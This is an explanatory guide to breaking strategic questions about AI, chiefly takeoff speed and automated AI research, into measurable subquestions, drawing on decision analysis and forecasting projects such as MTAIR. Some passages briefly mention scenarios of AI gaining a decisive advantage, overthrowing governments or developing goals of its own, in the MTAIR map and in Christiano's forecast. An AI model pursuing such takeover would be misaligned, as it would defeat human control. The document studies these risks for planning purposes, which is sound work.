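# How to break large strategic questions about AI into answerable empirical questions

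## What strategic AI questions are and why people split them up

A strategic question about artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad question about the technology's course that bears on what governments, companies, funders or researchers should do. Examples include whether the country that leads in AI will gain a lasting military advantage and how soon AI could do most office work. Nobody can look up or directly measure the answers, so analysts often split a strategic question into smaller ones that they can answer with data, then combine those answers to address the original question. This method, called decomposition, is older than AI research and does not always work.

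### One question that no single study settles

Much recent work on AI strategy depends on how fast AI will improve once AI systems do most AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe one possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* AI systems that do research and development (R&D) build better AI systems, those build better ones still, and advances that would have taken years arrive in months or less. Other people expect this loop to slow down early. It matters a lot who is right. Cotra (2026) argues in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that a six-month lead in AI would probably let one country impose its will on the rest if it translated into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. Cotra's case for slowing AI down rests on the same premise.

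No dataset contains the answer, most obviously because nobody has yet observed a company where AI does most of the research. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where AI completed 26% of R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Older records cover a period when people did the research and computing power grew quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains analysts credit to better software in those years may have depended on the extra computing power. Similarly, economists have checked the standard equations for research productivity against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion would involve.

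The wording is also vague. "Improve" could mean a lower pretraining loss or better performance on tasks such as coding. Pretraining loss measures how well a language model compresses text before the later training that teaches it to write code or solve science problems, so a model can become much better at coding while its pretraining loss stays the same. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that labs use loss, along with other measurements, to set limits on their own pace. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. "Takeoff speed", or how quickly AI goes from one level of capability or effect to a much higher one, has competing definitions because writers choose different levels. Chan and colleagues leave a precise definition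 of an intelligence explosion to future work.

The causes also interact. More and better AI researchers should speed progress up, but Chan and colleagues list several things that could slow it down: the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, limits on computing power and data, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and steps that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. More efficient training would shorten those runs, while a larger automated workforce would achieve little without the computers to test its ideas. We could therefore measure one cause perfectly and still not know how fast progress would be. The existing evidence is also limited. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks indirect, and they have no direct evidence on how far slow processes would hold progress back.

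Each available kind of evidence covers only a piece of this. Public benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, show what models can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that they cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. Staff surveys come from inside, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that one at Anthropic gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. A later METR team had much more access and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analysed the benchmarks.

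Asking experts does not settle the strategic question either. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees largely agreed that AI would progress from assistant to autonomous AI developer, but they disagreed about what would happen after that, which is what the strategic question is about. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading labs.

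### The basic terms

A *subquestion* is a smaller question whose answer helps answer the main one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, has three: how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees what its AI agents do, and how it allocates computing power. An outsider with access to the company's records could check the answers to all three, but nobody can check an answer to "how fast is AI development going?"

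A *crux* is a subquestion whose answer would change someone's view of the main question, so a crux for one person may not be a crux for another. Suppose one analyst expects an intelligence explosion only because small experiments seem to be a good guide to what works in very large models. Evidence that they are a poor guide would change that analyst's mind, but it wouldn't sway a colleague who thinks researchers will soon run out of good ideas anyway.

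A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event assuming that another does or does not happen. Say the first analyst gives a 40% chance that AI progress triples in speed by 2030 if small experiments are a good guide, and 10% if they are not. If the analyst thinks the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is half of 40% plus half of 10%, or 25%. The subquestion is a crux because the forecast would move to 40% or 10% depending on the answer. If both numbers had been 25%, learning the answer would not have changed the forecast.

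A *probability distribution* spreads probability over the values an unknown quantity could take. Chan and colleagues give an example in their discussion of *r*, the "returns to research effort". This number indicates whether, once AI does all AI research, the automated workforce would grow faster than new ideas become harder to find. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and if *r* stayed at such levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But the ranges that hold 90% of the probability run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. The central estimates alone don't show that two of these three ranges include values at which progress fades.

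A distribution also doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates the difference with a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have one on three more. A person could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, and 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. The answers differ because the person hasn't seen the die, and imagining more rolls wouldn't reveal what is on it. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance outweighs randomness in AI risk, so probability is not always the best tool. Analysts who fill a breakdown with guesses should therefore record which ranges come from data and which don't, since the two look the same on the page.

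### Where decomposition comes from

In 1772 Benjamin Franklin wrote to the scientist Joseph Priestley with advice on making a hard choice. Franklin would divide a sheet of paper into two columns, Pro and Con, write down reasons over three or four days, and then cross out reasons on opposite sides that balanced each other. He thought such choices were hard mainly because the reasons do not all come to mind at once. The Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), part of the US Central Intelligence Agency, quotes the letter in a chapter for intelligence analysts and adds that four variables have six possible pairwise relationships, while eight have 28, more than most people can hold in their heads.

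Decision analysis turned this habit into a discipline. According to the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, Ronald Howard coined the term in 1966 and Howard Raiffa published the first book on it in 1968. Raiffa saw the spirit of the field as "divide and conquer", which meant breaking a complex problem into simpler ones, thinking clearly about each, and joining the results by logic. Keeney, in *Decision Analysis*, calls it "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex for common sense alone. Decision analysis starts with a choice somebody has to make and breaks the problem down to help them make it.

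Physicists have a quicker way of splitting up questions. Enrico Fermi was known for making good estimates from almost no data, including one of the strength of the first atomic bomb test. Teachers still set "Fermi problems", in which students reach a rough figure by combining several smaller guesses.

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) opens with an everyday example, estimating the yearly circulation of a proposed magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea, but they would agree that the number lies between a thousand and 100 million, so they know more than they think. One way to use that knowledge is to start with the number of American households, roughly 130 million. If one in 100 keeps an exotic animal, that makes 1.3 million households, and if one in 50 of those would subscribe, a monthly magazine would have 26,000 subscribers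 and circulate 312,000 copies a year. Both fractions are invented, but a publisher can now see that the household count is solid, that a pet survey might supply the share of owners, and that the subscription rate is little more than a guess.

### Three aims that can come apart

The magazine estimate could give a better guess at the total. It could also show where two business partners disagree, if one thinks a tenth of owners would subscribe and the other thinks a fiftieth would. And it could help them decide what to find out before they spend any money. An estimate can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others.

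Most people split up a question to get a more accurate answer, but splitting doesn't guarantee one. MacGregor and Armstrong found in experiments that it helped people estimate very large, unfamiliar quantities but often made their other estimates worse. A breakdown can also give the right total when its parts are wrong. If the publisher guesses double the true share of owners and half the true subscription rate, the errors cancel and the circulation figure is exactly right. Anyone who used those two guesses to decide which animals to write about, or how hard to advertise, would still be misled.

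Breaking a question down can help locate a disagreement even if it doesn't produce a good estimate. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where experts kept talking past each other because they pictured the automation of AI research differently. Some pictured AI taking over a growing share of the work, with each gain making the next one easier. Some thought those gains would be too small to compound. Others expected a few tasks that AI cannot do to limit overall progress, or expected human researchers to keep finding new kinds of work that progress required. Writing out these views makes it easier to identify observations that could help distinguish them, such as whether researchers at AI companies keep having to take on new tasks that AI cannot do as it takes over their old ones.

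Even so, Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute, because each side can explain away contrary evidence. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one observer blames limited general intelligence and another blames poor software tools that somebody will soon fix. Toner and colleagues are still right to recommend collecting better indicators, because a government that has to act needs to know how much research AI is doing, even if the dispute is never settled.

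A larger exercise had a similar result. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and half sceptical. They spent eight weeks looking for cruxes that events would resolve by 2030. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had barely converged. The worried group's median probability of catastrophe had moved from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The questions that would most inform one group mostly differed from those that would most inform the other. The project clarified the disagreement but left most of it unresolved, and nobody can yet say which group's forecast for 2100 was more accurate.

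Choosing what to study next is a separate task, because a real disagreement can be irrelevant to the decision. The Center for the Study of Intelligence gives the example of a couple choosing between three cars. They divide 100 percent among attributes such as price and styling, score each car on each attribute, and multiply the scores by the weights. If they weight the attributes differently, they can see where they differ and by how much. In the worked example, though, cutting the weight on price to 20 percent and raising the weight on styling to 30 percent does not change which car scores highest, so a disagreement over those weights would not affect which car they buy.

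Chan and colleagues use their breakdown for AI research this way, to identify missing data. Better estimates of *r* would require companies to disclose how they divide R&D spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that do research. This request is much more specific than "more transparency", and a regulator could write it into a reporting rule.

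### The order of the work

A full decomposition runs through seven steps, here with the speed of AI progress as the example:

1. Fix the decision. A government might be choosing whether to make AI companies report how much of their research AI does.
2. Define the question so that an observer could later say what the answer was. For takeoff speed, this means naming the level at which the clock starts and the level at which it stops.
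3. Choose a form for the breakdown, such as a product of factors, a tree of conditional probabilities, or a model in which the causes feed back on one another.
4. Design a study for each part that data can reach, and mark the parts that will have to rest on judgment.
5. Recombine the answers, carrying the ranges through as well as the best guesses.
6. Rank the parts by how much it would help to learn more about each, either for the decision or for people's beliefs about the main question.
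7. Check whether anyone's view changed, and by how much.

In practice, people repeat the steps more than once. Studies cost money, so it makes sense to recombine and rank with rough guesses before paying for any. If a study proves impossible to design, the definition in the second step was usually too loose. The last step requires recording people's opinions at the start, because they remember their old opinions badly. The Forecasting Research Institute could report how little its participants' forecasts changed because it had collected them at both the beginning and the end of the project. Many of the participants who did change their forecasts gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard during the project.

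## Start from the decision and define the question

Breaking down a strategic question starts with writing down who has to decide, what their options are, and when they must decide. Otherwise, analysts tend to study whichever part of the question has the most data, even if no one's decision depends on it.

### A funder's choice

Suppose a foundation that funds AI safety research has to commit $20 million by 31 March 2027, and its board has two proposals. The first is a standby team for the months after AI companies automate their own research. The team would rehearse now, reserve computing power, and be ready to put the automated researchers to work on safety problems. If that period lasts years instead, companies and governments can set up such teams when they need them, and the foundation will have bought very little. The second proposal is a doctoral programme whose students would start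 producing useful results in about 2031. That money is mostly wasted if AI does all the research by 2029. The board could also split the money or hold some back for a year.

If the board asks how fast takeoff will be, its staff would do better to work backwards from the board's options than to answer directly. The doctoral programme makes sense if human researchers' work will still affect how companies build AI in 2031. The standby team makes sense if AI goes from automating AI research to outclassing human experts at nearly everything too quickly to assemble a team in between, say in under a year. The first condition is mainly about *timelines*, the dates at which AI reaches particular levels of capability, and only the second is about takeoff speed.

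Considering the arrival date and the gap separately shows that the board has to choose between the two proposals only if automated research arrives early and the gap is short. If it arrives in 2035 and the gap is four months, both proposals are useful. If it arrives in 2028 and the gap is six years, the students finish partway through the gap and the standby team is unnecessary.

The exercise also shows how much precision the board needs. Gaps of five years and fifteen years lead to the same grant, so the board doesn't need a study that can tell them apart. A study that reports in 2028 can't help with a choice in March 2027 unless the board holds money back, which is one argument for doing so. The staff can add probabilities and payoffs later.

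They should assign the probabilities to combinations of answers, because the two answers are related. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* points out that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff leaves more time beforehand, since the earlier systems do less to speed up research. But Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, also expects a faster takeoff if human-level AI is easy to build, in which case human-level AI would also come sooner.

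The same disagreement can change one decision-maker's choice and be irrelevant to another's. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that either number was high enough to require a serious plan, so a government deciding whether to write one can ignore the difference. The foundation can't ignore it, because Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. The doctoral programme looks sensible on Erdil's view and nearly pointless on Kokotajlo's.

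Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, rejects plans that need more time than 2027 might allow, and also plans that fail if the crucial events don't happen in 2027. Applied to single grants, this standard would rule out both of the foundation's proposals. It works better for the whole budget, where it favours splitting the money.

### Methods for problems that people describe differently

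Working backwards from a decision is easy once the options are clear, but a board may not agree on what its problem is. Operations research, which uses mathematics and structured analysis to help organisations run better, initially focused on well-defined tasks such as scheduling. From the 1960s onwards, practitioners, many of them British, developed *problem structuring methods* for groups whose members describe the problem differently. These methods rely more on diagrams and discussion than on calculation.

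John Friend and Allen Hickling set out one of them, the Strategic Choice Approach, in their 1987 book *Planning Under Pressure*. The approach has four modes, called shaping, designing, comparing and choosing. Groups move back and forth between the modes as they learn more. Hobbs (2023) lists the questions a group asks in each mode.

In shaping, the group lists the choices it faces and decides which to focus on. The foundation's board would probably find at least three: which project to fund, how long the grants should run, and how much money to keep in reserve.

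In designing, the board lists the options in each area and works out which ones can go together. Three choices of project (standby team, doctoral programme or both), two grant lengths (one year or five) and two reserves (none or half the money) make twelve combinations. A doctoral programme can't run on one-year grants, which rules out four. If half the money is too little to pay for both projects, that rules out one more and leaves seven packages to consider.

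Comparing the packages means asking what the group prefers and what effects each package would have. Rough judgments are enough at this stage. The board might note how well each package would work if the gap is short or long, and how hard it would be to reverse.

When choosing, the group decides what to do about its main uncertainties and how to move forward. Hobbs describes a tension here between pressure to commit early and the wish to stay flexible. The board might approve the standby team for a year, commission a short study, and put off the doctoral programme until September.

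For an empirical researcher, the most useful part of the approach is how it sorts uncertainties. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Choice Approach* lists three kinds: uncertainties about the working environment, about guiding values, and about related choices. How long the gap will last is an uncertainty about the working environment, and research can reduce it. If two trustees disagree about whether the foundation exists to prevent a disaster or to build up a field of study, the uncertainty is about values, and better forecasts won't settle it. Whether another funder is about to pay for a standby team is an uncertainty about related choices, which a phone call might resolve.

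Soft systems methodology, which Peter Checkland and colleagues developed at Lancaster University, is more useful when people disagree about purposes. A group using it draws a "rich picture" of the situation, including the people involved and their conflicts. It then writes several "root definitions", each describing the organisation's purpose from one point of view. One trustee's might be "a system for preparing for a sudden jump in AI capabilities", and another's "a system for training people who will understand AI". For each definition, the group works out what activities the system would need, compares these with what the organisation does now, and looks for changes everyone could accept.

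The evidence that these methods help is weak. It consists mostly of case reports, often by the consultants or academics who ran the workshops, in which participants say they understood the problem better afterwards. Controlled comparisons are rare, and a board makes a particular decision only once, so nobody can see how it would have gone without the workshop. The case for using them is that a workshop takes only a day or two and might prevent spending a year studying the wrong question.

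### The clairvoyant test

Once the staff have a question, they need to word it precisely. The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed testing a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but makes no judgments. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what any of it meant. "Will takeoff be fast?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as "takeoff" and "fast".

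Skilled forecasters can miss this kind of ambiguity for a long time. The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts of AI milestones, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had never made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed the opposite. The group now forecasts what would happen if AI progress went as fast as is technically feasible. Its members now mean the same thing, but if a slowdown does happen, the clairvoyant could not give the date they are forecasting, because the actual future would not contain it.

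The group's milestones have a similar problem. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without any AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so the clairvoyant would see no event to report. AI 2027's earlier *Takeoff Forecast* defined a SAR as a system that could do the best human researcher's job faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A company could reach the newer milestone first if it had enough AI researchers to make up for each being a little worse than the best human.

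A measure can also be easy to observe without anyone knowing which value matters. "Time horizon" is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI Futures Project used it to forecast the *automated coder*, an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the group's forecasting model because changing one assumption, whether time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the forecast from 2028 to 2049. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project was giving more weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Uplift is harder to measure than time horizon, but the group has a much better idea of what level of uplift would correspond to an automated coder.

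A question can pass the test and still not be a good one. The AI Futures Project used a survey to track how prominent AI had become in public life. The survey showed no progress, but AI seemed much more prominent to the forecasters than it had a year before, and they wondered whether they should have chosen another measure.

### Five definitions of takeoff speed

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the classic definition of takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. As AI Impacts summarises it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Cotra finds both endpoints imprecise, since it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence must be without naming what it can do. The categories are also too broad for the foundation's decision about a standby team, which depends on whether takeoff lasts six months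 or six years, since both count as moderate.

Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Davidson's report turns this test into a ratio, dividing each doubling time by the next. If the economy takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and 2 or less slow. In the historical data, the five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2, and the four before that, going back to 1100, had ratios between 2 and 3. A fast takeoff would therefore require a higher ratio than any since 1100.

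Output can behave differently from technology, though. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* imagines AI improving steadily while it is still a tiny part of the economy, so that growth barely changes until AI is about to transform everything. A reply to that post calculates how this would work if AI could replace people perfectly. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy starts when AI output equals human output. Total output then rises from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to the human level, which together with ordinary growth already doubled the economy, so takeoff was slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, takeoff isn't slow, because the one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and the economy has grown by only about an eighth, plus ordinary growth,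 in the four years before.

Davidson's main definition measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. It weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority, and "automate" means that there are enough computers to replace everyone doing the task. Davidson chose 20% because AI could reach 5% through a single success such as driving, while at 50% it might already have transformed the economy. Most of this interval comes before Bostrom's begins. Davidson thinks the larger disagreement is about this earlier period, and expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than a year.

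Cotra's measure, from February 2026, is a rate rather than a duration. It counts how many years of progress would fit into one calendar year once AI could do all the scientists' intellectual work, where a year of progress is the average over roughly the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries of progress happen within months or even days. On the slow view, AI has to automate the physical production of chips and everything else it depends on, so the change takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI poses an existential risk expect no takeoff at all, with research speeding up only modestly or just maintaining its old pace.

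The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the SAR to *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. METR also measures from the SAR, but to superintelligence and beyond. Forecasts of TED-AI are very sensitive to how quickly AI gets better at judgments that are hard to check. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model to separate two research skills: judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at large scale, and judging whether a good score reflects real value. The adapted model forecasts TED-AI in June 2027 if both skills improve at the original model's rate, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate.

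| Definition | What it measures | Data it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Agreed tests for both levels |
| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of world output comes before a one-year doubling | National accounts, with a way to price goods that AI makes very cheap |
| Davidson | Time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% | Tests of AI on tasks from many occupations, pay for each task, and the supply of chips |
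| Cotra | Years of progress in physical technology per calendar year | Long records of performance and cost in each field, with a way to combine them |
| Lifland and colleagues | Time from SAR to TED-AI | Company records of who does AI research, and comparisons with top experts on work that is hard to check |

### Agreement under one definition, disagreement under another

Suppose two government advisers both expect a SAR in mid-2027 and TED-AI six months later. They agree completely by the AI Futures Project's definition. The first adviser thinks that laboratories, factories and safety rules will limit physical technology to three years of progress per calendar year, and that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one. The second expects a hundred years of progress per calendar year and a sudden jump in output. Their forecasts differ by a factor of more than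 30 on Cotra's measure, and the first is a slow takeoff and the second a fast one on Christiano's test. Data from inside AI companies could show that both advisers were right about the six months without showing who was right about physical technology or world output.

Davidson's report describes the general problem as a difference between capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff. Regulation could keep very capable AI out of the economy for decades, which would make impact takeoff much slower than capabilities takeoff. Impact takeoff could also be the faster of the two, if businesses adopt advanced systems more quickly than they adopted weaker ones.

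People who expect the same future can also report different takeoff speeds. Cotra notes that those who give the earliest dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) often have a milder version of it in mind, which lengthens the takeoff they describe. Someone who thinks AGI arrived in 2026 and expects superintelligence in 2031 reports a five-year takeoff, while someone with the same expectations who won't use the word AGI until 2030 reports a one-year takeoff. Even within a single model, the speed can depend on which tasks are counted. Davidson's model gives a median of 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research, largely because AI may reach 20% of the research tasks earlier.

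Christiano's forecasts show that "slow" has little to do with when takeoff happens. In 2017, Christiano's best guess was that each doubling of world output would take about half as long as the one before, which is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. In November 2026, Christiano saw a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If such a system doubled world output during 2028, the takeoff would be fast, because output has recently grown by only about 3% a year, too slowly for a four-year doubling to have come first.

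The decision should therefore determine the definition. A defence ministry worried about new weapons needs something like Cotra's measure, and a finance ministry planning its tax revenue needs one based on output. Output would be a poor guide for the foundation, since Davidson warns that economic signs may appear long after AI has developed dangerous capabilities. The standby team would work between the SAR and TED-AI, so the AI Futures Project's gap fits best, once the staff have replaced both milestones with observable events. They might ask whether fewer than twelve months will pass between two events. The first event is the first quarter in which people do less than 1% of the research at a leading AI company, according to the company's own task records. The second is the first yearly trial in which blind graders prefer AI's work to that of leading experts in at least 45 of 50 listed professions.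 A clairvoyant could nearly answer that question, but would first need to know which companies count as leading and which professions are on the list.

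## Choose the form of the breakdown

The foundation's question now has two events and a twelve-month limit, but the staff have not yet split it into parts. They could do so in several ways, each with its own rule for combining the answers.

### Six forms and their rules

A *product of quantities* suits questions that begin with "how much" or "how many". The standby team might want to know how many AI researchers a company could run on the day it automates its research. Suppose the company has a million chips, sets aside a fifth of them for research agents, and runs two agents on each chip, and each agent does the work of three people. Multiplying these numbers gives the work of 1.2 million people. Checking that the units cancel to leave only people is a quick way to catch a missing factor.

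If three of those guesses could each be three times too high or too low, multiplying the three lowest values gives a total 27 times below the best guess, but the total would be that low only if all three guesses were too high. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so a range with the same confidence extends about a factor of seven either way. Analysts usually find this range by *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of a product is E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y), where E is the average and cov, the covariance, is positive if x and y tend to be high together. Multiplying the averages is correct only if the covariance is zero.

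A *chain of events* suits an outcome that requires several conditions to hold. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, gives one for a software-driven intelligence explosion. Further improvements in intelligence must not get steeply harder, there must be no ceiling just above the human level, and progress must depend on intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. The probability of the outcome is the product of the probabilities of the conditions, each estimated assuming that the earlier ones hold. With invented probabilities of 50%, 80% and 75%, the software-driven explosion has a 30% chance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI uses a longer chain.

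A *tree of alternative routes* suits an outcome that could happen in more than one way. The MTAIR post also has a hardware route, in which AI researchers design better chips, which allow more AI researchers to run and design even better chips. Say this route has a 20% chance and the software route has a 30% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 80% of 70%, or 56%, which leaves a 44% chance of an explosion. Adding the two probabilities gives 50%, which is too high because it double-counts the cases where both routes work. If the hardware route works only when the software route does, the chance of an explosion is 30%.

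The choice between a chain and a tree can matter more than the numbers. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, also from MTAIR, contrasts people who think disaster requires a series of failures with people who think survival requires a series of successes. If someone with no strong views gives each of six steps a 70% chance, the chance of disaster is 12% when disaster requires all six steps, and 88% when survival requires all six.

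When causes act on each other, analysts need a *causal model with feedback*. It tracks a few quantities, such as the number of AI researchers and the efficiency of their software, and calculates each period's values from the previous period's. Suppose an automated research team takes twelve months to build its successor. If each generation takes 70% as long as the last, ten generations take just over three years. The total is ten years if every generation takes equally long, and almost sixteen if each takes 10% longer than the last. Feedback models, including growth models of AI research, suit questions about speed, but a small error in one rate can change the answer by years.

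A *Bayesian network* suits questions with many interlinked parts, especially if evidence will arrive over time. It is a diagram with an arrow into each factor from every factor it directly depends on, called its parents. Each factor has a table giving its probability for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of the matching entries:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

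Suppose there is a 50% chance that the supply of chips keeps growing fast. AI has a 60% chance of doing most AI research by 2029 if chip growth stays fast, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The chance that AI progress triples in speed by 2030 is 60% with both fast chip growth and automated research, 20% with only automated research, 10% with only fast chip growth, and zero with neither. Weighting the four cases by their probabilities gives a 22% chance of tripling. If AI does come to do most AI research, that is also evidence of fast chip growth, whose probability rises to 75%. The chance of tripling then rises to 50%, whereas an analyst who treated chips and automation as unrelated would say 40%. An *influence diagram* adds the decision-maker's options and the value of each result to the network, so that software can compare the options.

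If nobody can defend any probabilities, a grid of scenarios may be the best form. *Morphological analysis*, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, lists the main dimensions of a problem, gives each a few possible values, and removes combinations that can't occur together. The foundation's board did something similar when it reduced twelve packages to seven. MTAIR's post describes takeoff by whether there is an intelligence explosion, whether capabilities jump suddenly, whether many projects end up with comparable AI, and which of four patterns economic growth follows. That makes 32 combinations, but the post assumes that two of the growth patterns require an explosion and the other two rule it out, which leaves 16. It places Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson and a generic sceptic in four of them. A planner could also check a policy against the other twelve,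 but the grid doesn't show how likely any of them is.

Analysts often combine forms. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* splits the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into scenarios, then estimates how often attackers attempt each one, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success would cause. If attackers make 200 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year.

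### Four tests of a sound breakdown

The parts should cover the whole question. MTAIR's two routes to an intelligence explosion, better software and better chips, don't quite do this, as the post acknowledges, because the two together might sustain an explosion even if neither could alone. The usual remedy is to add a branch for "some other way" with its own probability, which at least stops the analyst from treating unlisted routes as impossible.

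No two parts of the breakdown should count the same thing. For example, the returns to research effort, *r*, already account for ideas getting harder to find. An analyst who forecasts the speed of progress from *r* and then lowers the forecast because ideas are getting harder to find has counted that obstacle twice.

The analyst should write down how the parts depend on one another, including any dependencies the calculation ignores. In the two-route example, the answer could be from 30% to 50%, depending on how much the routes overlap. An analyst who doesn't know the overlap can report that range.

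Finally, the parts should be easier to estimate than the whole. MTAIR's model depends partly on how many fundamental breakthroughs remain before AI can do nearly all human intellectual work. The team proposed three categories: up to 9, 10 to 100, and more than 100. But this number is probably no easier to estimate than the whole, because the team hadn't settled what counts as a fundamental breakthrough, and it is hard to see how anyone could count the remaining ones without already knowing how to build such an AI.

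A breakdown can pass these tests for one person and fail them for another. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes two hypothetical forecasters, one who treats "institutional competence" as a single thing and one who separately considers how governments would handle each kind of crisis. Two questions that are nearly the same for the first forecaster are both essential for the second. The post suggests that each forecast using the other's breakdown, which would show whether they disagree about the probabilities or about how the parts fit together.

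### The MTAIR map

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disagreements about AI alignment, with arrows connecting related ones. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander later led Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), a project to add newer research and more of the debate to the diagram, and then to assign probabilities to the result. The team began publishing its map in 2021 and summarised it in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

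The map consists of modules, or groups of linked questions. Some cover inputs such as progress in hardware, AI research and neuroscience, as well as general arguments about intelligence, including comparisons with human evolution. These lead to modules on how and when developers will reach *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that can do or quickly learn almost all the information-processing work that matters to the economy. Further modules cover takeoff, whether trained systems will develop goals of their own, and how much different kinds of safety research would help. The final modules cover two kinds of catastrophe, one in which AI gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and one in which people gradually lose control.

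An arrow on the map means that the answer to one question is evidence about another, whether or not one causes the other. For example, an arrow runs from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs still needed, even though the breakthroughs determine the date. If HLMI is only a few years away, few breakthroughs can be left.

The discontinuity module covers whether capabilities will jump far ahead of the trend around HLMI without AI improving itself. If hardware is the last obstacle, the answer depends on whether a system with slightly too little computing power would be much less capable. If software is the last obstacle, a jump could happen in two ways. One missing piece might make all the others work, as with a simulation of a human brain that is useless until it is nearly complete. Or so few breakthroughs might remain that each is a big step. A surplus of computing power would make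 a jump larger but wouldn't cause one, because developers could use up the surplus gradually.

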